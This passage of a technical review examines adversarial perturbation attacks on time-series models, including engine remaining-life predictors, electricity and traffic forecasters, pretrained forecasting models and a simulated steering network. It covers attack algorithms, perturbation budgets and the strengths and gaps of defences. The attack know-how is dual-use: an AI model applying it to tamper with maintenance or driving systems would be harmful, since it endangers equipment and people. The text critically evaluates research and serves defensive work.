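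Attacks that treat each window separately ignore this limit and usually assign the same reading many contradictory changes. Su and colleagues instead look for a single change, p_t, for the readings at each time t. Their method, timestamp-wise gradient accumulation, adds up what all the windows containing a reading would gain from changing it:

g_t = Σ ∂J_i/∂v_t, summed over every window i that contains time t

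Here v_t is the reading and J_i is the squared error of the forecast made from window i. The method works as follows.

1. Start with p_t = 0 for every reading.
2. Add the current changes to the whole series and calculate the gradient of the forecast error for every window.
3. For each reading, add up the gradients from all the windows that contain it.
4. Move p_t a small step in the direction of this sum, combined with the directions from earlier rounds. Limit the total change to 10% of the reading.
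5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there have been ten rounds.

Suppose a reading appears in three windows, with gradients of +2, −1 and +0.5. These sum to +1.5, so the attacker raises the reading, even though this improves the forecast from the second window.

Su and colleagues tested the method on models that forecast the next 96 values from the previous 96. They used data on electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic, and four networks: FreTS (fully connected layers), SegRNN (recurrent), TimesNet (convolutional) and iTransformer (a transformer). They compared the method with eight existing attacks, including FGSM and PGD. These attacks can change the same reading differently in each window that contains it, so the team picked one of those changes at random.

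The table shows the increase in mean squared error. It is averaged over the four networks when each is attacked with its own perturbation, and over all pairs of different networks for transfer attacks.

| Dataset | Own network, accumulated gradients | Own network, best existing attack | Transfer, accumulated gradients | Transfer, best existing attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformers | 10.9% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
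| Electricity consumption | 25.7% | 8.4% | 8.0% | 4.4% |
| Road traffic | 9.5% | 3.1% | 2.1% | 0.6% |

Accumulating gradients clearly works better than picking a change at random, but the effects are modest for a budget of 10% of every reading. Because the errors are squared, a rise of 10.9% means the root mean square error grew by only about 5%. The largest figure, 25.7%, depends heavily on iTransformer, whose error rose by 56%, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three networks. Transfer sometimes failed completely, as on the traffic data, where perturbations computed on each of the other three networks slightly improved SegRNN's forecasts.

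The experiment has no random-noise control, but one of the existing attacks, which searches for perturbations by Bayesian optimisation without gradients, comes close. After the random picking, it changed the average error by between −1.0% and +0.9%, and its effect on a given network was nearly the same whichever network it had been computed for. This suggests that perturbations without a useful direction have almost no effect at this budget.

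The TimesNet results on the traffic data show most clearly how much an attack weakens when it must change a reading the same way in every window. FGSM raised the squared error by 86% when it could change a reading differently in each window, but by only 3.8% when it used one randomly picked change per reading. Accumulating gradients raised this to 15.5%, less than a fifth of the unrestricted effect. Three of the other unrestricted attacks raised the error by more than 100%.

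This comparison covers one network and one dataset, but it casts doubt on any result from an attack that treats overlapping windows separately. Mode and Hoque's per-input attacks on engine prognostics do this, so the errors they measured may be much larger than anyone could cause by altering the sensor readings themselves.

In a further test on the transformer data, Su and colleagues found that the error grew as they raised the budget from 5% to 20% of each reading. A single round of their method achieved almost the full effect, so most of the benefit comes from adding up the gradients, not from repeating the calculation. All the attacks weakened as the input window grew from 48 to 120 steps, which Su and colleagues attribute to the extra context in a longer window. Another possible reason is that each reading belongs to more windows when the windows are longer, so a single change has to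 be a compromise between more of them.

Their perturbation is not universal. Each reading gets its own change, which is the same in every window that contains the reading, so an attacker has no single pattern to reuse. An attacker also could not calculate the perturbation live. The last window that includes a reading extends 95 steps beyond it, and scoring the forecast from that window requires the true values of the next 96 steps. The attacker would have to know the series 191 steps ahead, which is almost eight days in hourly data. The results therefore show what someone with complete hindsight could achieve under the overlap constraint.

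### What the constraint leaves of a fixed pattern

The overlap constraint is much stricter for a universal perturbation because every window must receive the same pattern. The derivation below is original to this report.

Let U_{l,d} be the change that the pattern makes to sensor d in row l of the window. The window has L rows and D sensors and moves forward s steps at a time. A reading in row l of one window is in row l − s of the next. It can carry only one change, so

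U_{l,d} = U_{l−s,d} for every row l > s.

The pattern must therefore repeat every s rows, which leaves s × D free numbers as long as the windows overlap. The values below are for the turbofan experiment, with 80 rows and 14 sensors.

| The window moves forward by | Free numbers | Possible pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cycle | 14 | one constant offset per sensor |
| 10 cycles | 140 | a 10-cycle pattern, repeated eight times |
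| 40 cycles | 560 | a 40-cycle pattern, repeated twice |
| 80 cycles or more | 1,120 | any pattern |

When a model updates its prediction every cycle (s = 1), the pattern of 1,120 free numbers that Basak and colleagues computed shrinks to 14 constant offsets, one for each sensor.

How much of the effect survives depends on how the network uses its window. Write w_{l,d} for the gradient of the prediction, and assume that the network is roughly linear for such small changes. With a budget of ε, the best unrestricted pattern shifts the prediction by

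ε · Σ_d Σ_l |w_{l,d}|,

while the best set of constant offsets shifts it by

ε · Σ_d |Σ_l w_{l,d}|.

In the second formula, a sensor's gradients cancel where their signs differ between rows, just as they can cancel between inputs. In the made-up example from the turbofan section, every gradient was 3, so nothing cancelled and constant offsets of 0.01 would still add 34 cycles to the predicted life. Suppose instead that each sensor's gradient is 3 in 60 of the 80 rows and −3 in the other 20. The unrestricted pattern still adds 34 cycles, but constant offsets add only 17. If a network used only the difference between the newest and oldest readings, a constant offset would have no effect.

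The turbofan networks probably lie between these extremes. The FD001 sensors drift steadily with wear, so both the level of a reading and its trend help to predict remaining life. Recomputing the perturbation with only 14 free numbers and measuring the fooling rate again would show where the networks lie, but Basak and colleagues did not report such a test. Until someone does, their fooling rates of 87% and 82% apply only to an attacker who can alter complete windows.

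Such an attacker has to work inside the software, after it has assembled the window and before the model receives it. A program must read a stored number to add 0.01 to it, so an attacker in this position already has access to the live data and loses most of the advantage of not needing to know the input. Someone who physically interferes with a sensor might shift its reading without knowing the value, but can use only the 14 offsets.

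A constant offset also looks like calibration drift, the gradual error that sensors develop with age. This could help an attacker, because an engineer who notices the offset may blame the sensor. But ordinary maintenance could also defeat the attack by accident, since recalibrating the sensor or comparing it with a second one would reveal the offset.

The small number of offsets also makes the attack much easier to test for. If each offset is either +0.01 or −0.01, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, compared with 2¹¹²⁰ for an unrestricted pattern, and a manufacturer could try all 16,384 on recorded engine data. The same test would show how much slight, genuine sensor miscalibration affects the model's predictions.

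In the first cycle of the attack, the offsets alter only the newest row of the window, and they take 80 cycles to reach every row. Until then, the network receives a window in which all 14 readings jump at the same point. The prediction may react quite differently to this jump than to a constant offset. For an engine that lasts 200 cycles, this phase takes up 40% of its life.

### A waveform that works from any starting point

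An attacker can avoid being limited to constant offsets by letting the pattern differ between windows. For example, the attacker can play a fixed waveform on a loop, so that each window receives a shifted copy of it. With a loop of 80 cycles, the attacker can again choose all 1,120 numbers freely, but the waveform has to work at 80 different alignments.

A team at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government research centre, developed such an attack for sound and electrical signals. Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, moved the waveform by a random amount of time, t, at every step of its training, so that it could not come to depend on one alignment. They store the waveform as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Shifting it then only requires multiplying the coefficient of each frequency k by

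e^{i2πkt/T},

where T is the length of the loop. For k = 0 this factor is always 1. The zero-frequency part of a waveform is its constant offset, which is why an offset is the one pattern that survives any shift unchanged.

The team attacked two classifiers. One recognised ten spoken words in one-second recordings, and the other identified 20 household devices from tenth-of-a-second voltage samples. They counted only inputs that the classifier got right before the attack. The attack had a tenth of the signal's power, so its amplitude was almost a third of the signal's, which is far larger than a change of 0.01 of a sensor's range.

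Training with random shifts made the attack almost independent of timing. On spoken words, it succeeded on 30% to 37% of inputs wherever the recording began. A version trained without shifts succeeded on 35% when exactly aligned, but on less than 15% otherwise. On household devices, the success rate was 70% to 73% at every alignment. On a second network with the same design and training data, the success rate was almost the same for household devices but fell to between 15% and 20% for spoken words.

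Coda and colleagues also kept the waveform's frequencies close to those of the original signal, so that a filter could not easily remove it. When they filtered out all but the low frequencies of the speech recordings, their attack still succeeded on at least 32% of inputs, while the success rate of an ordinary universal perturbation fell from 40% to below 20%.

This restriction may make the attack less effective against a very different model. On Deep Speech, a program that transcribes speech, the attack changed 51% of the transcripts that had been correct, only slightly more than the 48% changed by random noise of the same power. A version with a looser frequency limit changed 74%.

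All these tests added the waveform to recordings on a computer. The laboratory's report, also called *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series* (DeSmet, Girard and colleagues, 2023), leaves testing in a real environment to future work.

A looped waveform may also not work as well on a regression model, at least for an attacker who wants errors in one direction. In the linear approximation, the waveform's average effect over a full loop depends only on its mean, because every value in the loop passes through every row of the window. The oscillations around the mean raise the prediction at some times and lower it by the same total amount at others. An attacker who wants to make an engine's remaining life look longer on average therefore can't do better than constant offsets at the limit of the budget.

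A classifier is easier to fool with an oscillation because a push in any direction may change the label. The linear argument has limits, however, because a network might predict more wear in response to any rapid vibration, whatever its timing. An oscillation would then shift the prediction consistently.

### Attacks that compute while the data arrive

An attacker can also perturb a live stream without a precomputed pattern. In *INTARG*, Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues (2026) calculate a new perturbation from the latest readings, but only when they expect it to do unusual damage. They tested this on models that forecast homes' electricity use one minute ahead. A minute is enough time to compute a small network's gradient, so an attack that calculates a new perturbation for each input can easily keep up.

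With each forecast, the system calculates an interval that should contain the true value. The attack goes ahead only if this interval is among the widest tenth or so of recent intervals. It then computes the perturbation with FGSM, BIM or a related method, using budgets of 0.05 to 0.15 on readings scaled from 0 to 1.

According to the abstract, the attack raises the prediction error up to 2.42 times while altering fewer than 10% of time steps. The baseline for this figure is the error under an existing attack that alters a similar share of time steps without choosing them by interval width, not the error before the attack. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues also calculate the error only over the attacked steps, so the figure does not describe the forecasts as a whole.

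Another problem is that they choose these steps by treating a wide interval as a sign that the model is confident, which is the reverse of the usual reading. A forecast of "between 1 and 5 kilowatts" is less certain than one of "between 2 and 3". They themselves explain elsewhere that intervals widen when demand is volatile. The attack therefore targets the moments that are hardest to predict, when the error would probably be large even without interference.

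Their results fit this explanation. On data from 25 houses in Texas, tripling the FGSM budget from 0.05 to 0.15 raised the error on the selected steps only from 0.230 to 0.257. Under the comparison attack, the error rose from 0.098 to 0.161. Extending both trends back to a budget of zero gives errors of about 0.22 and 0.07 with no attack. This rough calculation suggests that the choice of time steps could account for the whole difference between the two attacks. Reporting the clean error on the selected steps would show whether it does.

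Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe an attack that perturbs the input only at selected steps. But consecutive windows share most of their readings, so a reading altered for one forecast would have to return to its true value for the next, which is impossible if the attacker changed it at the sensor. As described, the attack, like the unrestricted turbofan pattern, only works on windows that the software has already assembled. An attacker who can alter those windows can also read them, and at one forecast per minute has time to compute a perturbation for each. The fixed pattern then has little practical advantage, except that it does not require a copy of the model during the attack.

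## The turbofan attack repeated in 2026, with defences in place

In November 2026, Arunkumar and colleagues attacked a newer engine model with a fixed perturbation and measured how much four defences limited its effect. Without a defence, the perturbation moved the predicted remaining life by 65.3 cycles on average, and 70.2% of the windows from healthy engines produced a false alarm. The 2021 attack by Basak and colleagues instead made engines appear to have more life left than they had.

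### The model, the perturbation and the alarm rule

The newer model is a bidirectional LSTM, which reads each window forwards and backwards. Arunkumar and colleagues trained it three times from different random starting values and averaged the predictions. Each window covers 30 cycles instead of 80, and the test used all 10,196 windows from the 100 test engines in FD001. The model's RMSE on clean data is 13.5 cycles, close to that of the LSTM in *Predictive Maintenance*.

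The training data cap remaining life at 125 cycles, so an engine with 190 cycles left is labelled 125. A new engine shows hardly any wear, so differences above the cap are hard to predict from its sensors. According to *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (2026), most deep-learning papers on this dataset have used the 125-cycle cap since 2018.

Arunkumar and colleagues computed U by maximising the model's mean squared error on a batch of training windows. They then tested U on other engines, which removes one doubt about the 2021 result. However, they don't report ε, so readers can't tell whether the pattern is as small as the 0.01 used in 2021, or whether an engineer would notice it in a plot. They also give results for only one value of ε, so the experiment doesn't show how the error grows with ε.

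The experiment adds the complete pattern to every window, not just constant offsets, so the results again assume an attacker inside the software.

A fixed rule turns each prediction into a recommendation to maintain now, inspect or do nothing. The rule allows a margin of 27.9 cycles on either side of the prediction, chosen so that the range contains the true value about 90% of the time on clean data. A false alarm is a recommendation to maintain now for an engine with more than 60 cycles left.

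The paper's stated rule is to recommend immediate maintenance when the upper end of the margin is below 25 cycles. A prediction would have to fall below −3 to trigger the alarm, and an average shift of 65 cycles could not lower the predictions for most healthy engines that far. A later calculation in the paper uses the lower end instead, so any prediction below about 53 triggers the alarm, and only this version fits the reported rates.

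It also suggests why about 30% of healthy windows produced no false alarm. If the model predicts 125 cycles, a 65-cycle shift lowers the prediction to 60, just short of triggering the alarm. In a second test, the attack began only when an engine's capped remaining life started to fall, and every healthy window then produced a false alarm. A slightly higher threshold would therefore probably have raised the 70.2% false-alarm rate a lot.

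Arunkumar and colleagues do not report how often these false alarms occur on clean data or how often random noise causes them. Their cost figures imply that, with one of the defences running, fewer than 2% of decisions on 300 clean windows led to unnecessary maintenance. Ordinary prediction error therefore probably explains very little of the 70.2%.

### Why the predictions fell instead of rising

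The two attacks had different goals. Basak and colleagues counted only overestimates as successes, whereas squared error is the same for an overestimate and an underestimate of equal size. An attack that maximises squared error therefore shifts predictions in whichever direction they are easier to move.

Arunkumar and colleagues measured this difference by running PGD on individual test windows. The attack could raise predictions by a median of 8.8 cycles and lower them by a median of 67.0. If the clean prediction is correct, a fall of 67 cycles adds 58 times as much squared error as a rise of 8.8.

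The cap is a likely cause of this imbalance, although the experiment did not test this. No training label was above 125, and many predictions start close to that value, so they have little room to rise and more than 100 cycles to fall. Training the same network with and without the cap would show how much the cap contributes.

Two older experiments in *Overcoming Adversarial Perturbations in Data-driven Prognostics Through Semantic Structural Context-driven Deep Learning* (Zhou, Canady and colleagues, 2020) fit this explanation. Both ran PGD on LSTMs trained on FD001. One also maximised squared error, but the predictions mostly rose. The other aimed directly for higher predictions, and with ε = 0.1 the average error of one network reached 128 cycles. Since remaining life can't be negative, overestimates of that size put the average prediction above 125, so this network had no effective ceiling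 there.

Kundu, Siddique and colleagues (2023), in *RobustPdM*, attacked networks from the research group that supplied the 2021 models. Under BIM, one prediction from their CNN rose from 125 to 250 cycles. This shows that a squared-error attack can push predictions up if the model's output range allows it.

The direction of the error matters because a missed failure costs far more than a false alarm. Arunkumar and colleagues assume $50,000 for a missed failure and $200 for a false alarm. They did not fit a fixed perturbation to cause overprediction, so whether one could make this capped model overlook a failing engine remains open. Perturbations computed separately for each window made the rule recommend no action for at most 22.1% of windows with fewer than 25 cycles left.

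### Four defences against the fixed perturbation

Only adversarial training changes the model. The other three defences refer suspicious windows to a person, which causes some unnecessary checks even when there is no attack. The test engines have about 102 windows each, so each percentage point of false alarms on clean data means roughly one unnecessary check per engine.

| Defence | Healthy windows still producing a false alarm | Clean windows referred to a person |
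|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | – |
| Adversarial training | 3.7% | – |
| Outlier detector (Mahalanobis distance) | 0% | 1.9% |
| Abstaining when uncertainty is wide | 23.5% | 5.0% |
| Physical-consistency check | 0.6% | 2.7% |

Defences that stop a fixed perturbation can do much worse against an attacker who adapts to them.

#### Adversarial training

Adversarial training adds perturbed windows to the training data and labels them with the correct remaining life, so that the network learns to predict well despite the perturbation. It raises no alarms, but it slightly increased the model's RMSE on clean data, from 13.5 to 14.1 cycles. Part of this difference could be chance, since *Predictive Maintenance* reports an average RMSE of 13.86 with a spread of 0.58 over several training runs of its LSTM.

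Arunkumar and colleagues computed the perturbation on the original model and applied it to the retrained one, so the 3.7% measures transfer. In 2021, perturbations transferred almost completely between an LSTM and a GRU. Adversarial training may therefore change what a network responds to more than switching to a related architecture does, although the two experiments differ in other ways.

#### The outlier detector

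The outlier detector measures how unusual a window is compared with clean data, using the Mahalanobis distance:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the average clean window, and the covariance matrix Σ describes how much each reading varies and which readings vary together. Suppose two temperatures usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. D is about 1.0 when both are one standard deviation above average. It rises to about 4.5 when one is a standard deviation above and the other a standard deviation below, although each reading is still the same distance from its own average.

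This detector flagged every attacked window. The result supports the earlier suggestion that the networks react to patterns that real wear would not produce, since a high distance marks such patterns. But ε is missing, and a detector that catches a large perturbation may not catch a smaller one.

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0%, the maintenance team has no automatic predictions during an attack if the detector refers every window to a person. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the model continues to give predictions.

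#### Abstaining when uncertainty is wide

The third defence compares predictions from the three trained copies and refers a window to a person when they disagree too much. It flagged 61.8% of attacked windows, fewer than either of the other two checks, and raised the most alarms on clean windows.

The weak result probably has the same cause as transfer. The three copies were trained on the same engines, so a fixed pattern can push all their predictions in the same direction. They then agree closely on a wrong answer, and the check wrongly treats this agreement as certainty.

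#### The physical-consistency check

The fourth defence relies on the fact that an engine's capped remaining life can never rise and can fall by at most one cycle per operating cycle. A sudden drop of 65 cycles is therefore impossible, even if the new prediction is plausible on its own. A simpler check that only requires predictions to lie between 0 and 125 caught none of the attacked engines, because the lowered predictions stayed within that range.

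The check compares each new prediction with earlier predictions it accepted for the same engine. Suppose the last five accepted predictions were 84, 80, 83, 79 and 81 cycles, made 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 cycles ago.

1. Subtract the age of each prediction, which gives 79, 76, 80, 77 and 80.
2. Take the median, 79, as the expected remaining life.
3. Allow for ordinary prediction error. With a history of five, the tolerance is 18.2 cycles, so the check accepts anything from 60.8 to 97.2.
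4. A clean prediction of 77 passes. If the perturbation lowers it by 65.3 cycles to 11.7, the check flags it and does not add it to the history.

Near the cap, the check does not subtract the age when it sets the upper limit, because a healthy engine can stay at 125 for many cycles.

The results in the table use a longer history of 30 predictions and a tolerance of about 20 cycles. This version accepted 5.7% of the attacked healthy windows, but in most of those the prediction had not fallen far enough to cause a false alarm.

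The attack did more damage when Arunkumar and colleagues left the perturbation on from the moment the capped remaining life began to fall. It then caused false alarms in 14.2% of healthy windows, compared with 100% without an effective check. The check still flagged every engine before its first false alarm, so a maintenance team would have been warned.

The same check also flags predictions that rise, but its 20-cycle tolerance is wide compared with the errors that mattered in 2021. The LSTM's average error then was 48%. An overestimate of that size exceeds 20 cycles only when more than about 42 cycles remain, so it could pass unnoticed closer to failure.

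#### Setting the tolerance

The tolerance determines how often the check raises false alarms. Arunkumar and colleagues aimed to flag no more than 5% of a clean engine's windows on average. At first they treated each window as a separate case, but with a history of five predictions the check flagged 14.0% of clean windows. Rejected predictions do not enter the history, so it becomes outdated and can cause a run of further rejections.

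They therefore set the tolerance using complete engine records. For m clean engines, they add up the share of windows flagged on each and widen the tolerance until

(sum of the shares + 1) / (m + 1) ≤ 0.05.

The extra 1 allows for a new engine on which every window raises an alarm. With 19 engines, the condition holds only if none raises an alarm, and with fewer it can't hold. This calibration reduced clean alarms from 14.0% to 3.4% for the five-prediction version. The 30-prediction version already met the condition.

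The guarantee covers only the average across engines, so the check can flag more clean windows on individual engines. On a tenth of the engines, the 30-prediction version flagged at least 7.6% of clean windows. The guarantee also requires records from similar machines, which an operator may not have. Arunkumar and colleagues tried a ten-prediction version on real data from an air-production unit on the Porto metro. Those data contain only two failures, so the guarantee did not apply, and the check flagged 7.5% of clean windows.

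#### A weaker attack on harder data

The fixed perturbation had far less effect on FD004, a subset of the engine data with six operating conditions and two types of fault. It raised the RMSE from 14.9 to 19.5 cycles and caused false alarms on 4.9% of healthy windows. Different operating conditions may make gradients vary more from one window to the next, which would weaken a single perturbation applied to all of them. This is only one possible explanation, and the unreported ε makes it harder to judge.

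The physical-consistency check was also less reliable there. It flagged 53.9% of the 154 attacked engines before their first false alarm, compared with all engines on FD001. The severe result for an undefended model thus comes from FD001, the easiest subset.

### Earlier defences, tested only on per-input attacks

The 2026 experiment tested its defences against a universal perturbation, whereas the earlier studies by Zhou, Kundu, Krishan and their colleagues used only per-input attacks. At equal budgets, per-input tests are in principle stricter, provided the attack comes close to the worst case.

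Zhou and colleagues tried to disrupt perturbations by deleting parts of the input at random. Their system zeroed about 40% of the readings, rebuilt the window with a second network, and made a prediction. It repeated this ten times and averaged half of the results. It was more likely to delete readings from strongly correlated sensors in the same part of the engine, since an attack would probably move them together.

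At ε = 0.02, this halved the mean absolute error under attack from 47.1 to 23.5 cycles, but it also raised the error on clean data from 13.4 to 19.1 cycles. Adding random noise to the training data without deleting any readings made the network more vulnerable, raising its error under the same attack to 65.4 cycles.

Kundu and colleagues used adversarial training on four types of network, including a bidirectional LSTM. They used the same 37 engines and budget of 0.3 as Mode and Hoque, and added PGD to the attacks. They report an RMSE of 26.35 cycles for the LSTM under BIM, which supports the lower of the two conflicting earlier figures.

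The two defences were ordinary adversarial training and a variant that also replaces the network's weights with approximations. Ordinary training raised the RMSE on clean data by 3.5% to 4.3%, and the variant raised it by 2.0% to 3.4%. Both seemed to remove nearly all the error that the attacks added. For the CNN under BIM, the error rose by 0.54 cycles after ordinary training and 0.37 after the variant, compared with more than 20 without a defence.

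The abstract reports that robustness improved by up to 54 times, and the paper describes the variant as 11 times more robust than ordinary training. The 11 appears to come from subtracting 43 from 54, the two improvement factors. The errors differ by 0.17 cycles, which is too little to matter in maintenance.

A more serious doubt is whether the attack found the worst-case error. At ε = 1.3, the GRU trained with the variant had an RMSE of only 8.05 cycles under the strongest version of PGD. Readings are scaled from 0 to 1, so that budget lets an attacker replace any reading with any other and make a worn engine's window identical to a new engine's. No model that sees only the window could then tell the two apart, so the worst-case error would be far above 8 cycles.

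Under an FGSM attack with the same budget, the RMSE was 5.65, lower than the 5.9 without an attack. Kundu and colleagues probably computed the perturbations on the original networks and reused them on the retrained ones. If so, their results measure resistance to transferred perturbations, as does the 3.7% in the 2026 experiment.

*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting* (Krishan, Mohapatra and Sengupta, 2024) applied adversarial training to models that forecast a household's electricity use and the time until hard disks fail. On the electricity data, scaled from 0 to 1, BIM with ε = 0.25 raised the RMSE from 0.076 to 0.458. Adversarial training reduced it to 0.107.

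Adversarial training reportedly cut the error under attack by up to 72.41% for electricity and 94.81% for hard disks. The hard-disk figure overstates the gain in robustness because retraining also made the model much more accurate on clean data, lowering its RMSE from 0.0715 to 0.0129. A fair comparison would include a model given the same amount of extra training without perturbed data.

### Pretrained forecasting models

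Developers train some newer forecasting models once on large collections of time series from many fields, and users then apply them to their own data without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six of these models on eight datasets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather. They computed a separate perturbation for each input, so they did not test universal perturbations, and they left defences to future work.

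The table shows the range of increases in forecast error across the eight datasets. SimBA is a black-box attack that tries random changes and keeps those that worsen the forecast.

| Model | Increase under PGD | Increase under SimBA |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 1,459% to 4,879% | 96% to 399% |
| TimeMoE | 4% to 81% | 37% to 160% |
| UniTS | 6% to 146% | −1% to 23% |
| Moirai | 31% to 163% | 6% to 72% |
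| Chronos | – | 5% to 111% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 52% to 250% |

Chronos and TabPFN-TS have no PGD results because they sort readings into bins, which leaves no usable gradient. SimBA did more damage to TimeMoE than PGD did on all eight datasets, although PGD had full access to the model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that TimeMoE's switching between specialised subnetworks disrupts the gradient. Its low PGD figures therefore don't show that the model is robust. UniTS held up well under SimBA but was more vulnerable to PGD on most datasets.

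The perturbation budgets were often large, although Zhang and colleagues describe some of these perturbations as minimal. They allowed each reading to change by up to ε times the variance of the input, with ε ranging from 0.25 to 1. For a series with a variance of 1, the upper limit is one standard deviation. The variance also depends on the unit of measurement. Switching from kilometres to metres multiplies the readings by 1,000 but the variance by a million, so the same ε allows a relative change 1,000 times as large. This makes it difficult to compare vulnerability between datasets.

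Zhang and colleagues also found that longer inputs can make the attack stronger. When PGD could alter half of the readings, extending the input from 128 to 512 time steps increased the forecast error more than sevenfold. In Su and colleagues' test on overlapping windows, however, attacks weakened as the input grew. The overlap constraint may explain the difference, since Zhang and colleagues could choose new changes for every input.

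Testing these models with a universal perturbation would be especially useful because many users run identical copies. Where the developer publishes the weights, an attacker can compute the perturbation on the target model instead of relying on transfer from a surrogate. A perturbation that works across such varied data may still be hard to find, since electricity use, traffic and weather have much less in common than windows from engines of the same type.

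## Steering a simulated car with one fixed image perturbation

A steering model's predictions affect the camera images it receives next, whereas predictions of an engine's remaining life don't affect its sensor readings. In *Adversarial Driving*, Wu, Yunas and colleagues (2021) attacked a steering network while it drove a simulated car. With the same perturbation budget, a fixed perturbation moved the steering angle by 0.11 on average, on a scale from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and a per-image attack moved it by 0.48. The per-image attack sent the car off the road within seconds, while the fixed one mainly made sharp corners difficult.

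Wu and Ruan (2021) published the first version under the same title, as a short demonstration that tested each attack at one strength. The version presented at an IEEE conference in 2023 tests five strengths and adds random noise of equal size as a control. Later revisions left its result tables and running times unchanged. Wu's doctoral thesis (2024) includes both attacks.

### The network and the point of attack

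The target is a network design from NVIDIA that computes a steering angle directly from one front-camera image, with no separate steps for finding lanes or other cars. Each image has 160 × 320 pixels with three colour values each, so the input is 153,600 numbers. Five convolutional layers and four fully connected layers, with about 2.9 million weights in total, reduce these numbers to the steering angle.

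Wu and colleagues trained the network on about 8,000 images of human driving in a simulator that the education company Udacity built for a course on self-driving cars. They trained two more copies, one for a different simulator and one for a small real robot. They report that all three were vulnerable, but they give measurements only for the Udacity simulator.

The attack inserted the perturbation between the camera and the network, which takes the same kind of access as an attack on an engine monitor's data path. Unlike in the turbofan case, the inputs do not overlap, because the steering network reads one image at a time. The attacker can therefore add the complete pattern of 153,600 numbers to every frame.

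### Measuring the effect without a true steering angle

Studies on recorded images can use the human driver's steering angle as the true value. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (Chernikova, Oprea and colleagues, 2019) used it to evaluate a per-image attack on 100 images. The attack raised the squared error by a factor of 2.4 for the median image and by a factor of more than 20 for a tenth of the images.

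In a live attack, there is no human steering angle to compare with the network's, because nobody is steering alongside it and the car soon reaches positions that no human driver recorded. Wu and Ruan add that even one experienced driver may steer differently in the same situation, so there is no unique correct angle. They therefore measure the shift from the network's own output on the unperturbed image. They argue that a network too inaccurate to serve as a reference would be dangerous without any attack.

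This choice keeps the network's ordinary errors out of the result. It also leaves no usable gradient of the error at the clean image, so Wu and colleagues apply FGSM to the steering angle itself:

x′ = x ± ε · sign(∇f(x))

The plus sign steers the car to the right and the minus sign to the left.

The shift compares two outputs for the same image, so it excludes accumulated drift. If the attack has already pushed the car to the edge of the road, the reference is what the network would output at the edge.

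Wu and Ruan also divided each shift by the clean angle, but the resulting figures are much less useful because a clean angle close to zero gives a very large ratio even when the shift is small. Their per-image attack produced an average relative deviation of 952% to the left and 2,405% to the right, although the absolute deviations were almost the same, at 0.51 and 0.52.

They call an attack successful if, on average, it moves the steering angle more than random noise does. They don't judge success frame by frame, so there is no fooling rate. An average shift of 0.11 could come from similar shifts on every frame or from large shifts on a few.

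### Training the fixed perturbation on a driving record

Training builds up the perturbation U one image at a time and clips it, much as Basak and colleagues did with engine data, but the aim is to change the sign of the model's output instead of causing a 10% overestimate. The attacker first chooses a direction. To make a pattern that steers left, the attacker puts each image in a driving record through these steps.

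1. If the steering angle with the current U is already negative, meaning left, leave U as it is.
2. Otherwise, follow the gradient in small steps until the angle becomes negative. This gives a temporary change for that image.
3. Add only a small fraction of the temporary change to U, 1/2,000 with the published settings, and clip U to ±ε.

Training goes through the whole record 500 times.

If the network steers 0.20 to the right on one frame, training finds a change to the image that brings the angle to −0.01 and adds a two-thousandth of that change to the pattern U. Adding such a small fraction stops any single frame from dominating U. Wu and colleagues found that larger updates made the deviation grow faster at first, but that it could decline after about 100 steps.

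### Deviation at five attack strengths

The table gives the mean absolute deviation of the steering angle over 800 attacks at each strength. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| ε | Random noise | Fixed perturbation | Per-image attack | Fixed as a share of per-image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.0373 | 0.1448 | 26% |
| 1 | 0.0020 | 0.1109 | 0.4779 | 23% |
| 2 | 0.0048 | 0.1294 | 0.7329 | 18% |
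| 4 | 0.0150 | 0.1131 | 1.4895 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.0278 | 0.1275 | 2.4469 | 5% |

Here ε appears to count steps on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. Parts of the paper instead describe a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length, of at most 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1. But changing every pixel value by just 1/255 already gives a length of about 1.5, so the limit only makes sense if it applies to the largest change in any single value, which is how the training algorithm defines ε.

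The random-noise control is fair because it adds or subtracts the full ε at every value in the image. The comparison leaves little doubt that the perturbation's direction matters, since even the weakest fixed perturbation, at ε = 0.1, moved the steering more than random noise did at ε = 8. The advantage shrinks as the budget grows. The fixed perturbation moved the steering 55 times as much as the noise at ε = 1, but less than five times as much at ε = 8.

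The figures for the smallest budget, ε = 0.1, are puzzling. A network should behave almost linearly over such tiny changes, so a tenfold increase in the budget should produce a tenfold increase in the shift. Between ε = 0.1 and ε = 1, the shift from random noise did grow about tenfold, but the shifts from both attacks grew only about threefold. At ε = 0.1, the per-image attack also produced about 700 times as large a shift as the noise, while a linear model with 153,600 inputs allows a ratio of at most about 490.

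The live setting may be responsible, because each attack steers the car to different places. The figures may therefore average over different images, and the network may react more strongly to some of them. Running every attack on the same recorded images would remove this doubt.

### Why a larger budget stopped helping

The effect of the fixed attack almost stopped growing after ε = 1. Raising ε eightfold increased its average deviation by only 15%, while the deviation under the per-image attack quintupled. In the 2021 turbofan experiment, by contrast, the error under a fixed perturbation kept rising with ε.

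Wu and colleagues place the start of the plateau at ε = 2 and attribute it to limited generalisation. They say a stronger pattern raises the steering angle for some images and lowers it for others, which adds variation but leaves the average deviation stable. Increases and decreases could cancel in a signed average, but the table reports absolute deviations, which can't cancel. Shifts of +0.3 and −0.3 have an average of zero but an average absolute size of 0.3, so more variation of this kind should have raised the figures.

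A limit on the network's output can't explain the plateau either, because the per-image attack moved the same output by 2.4.

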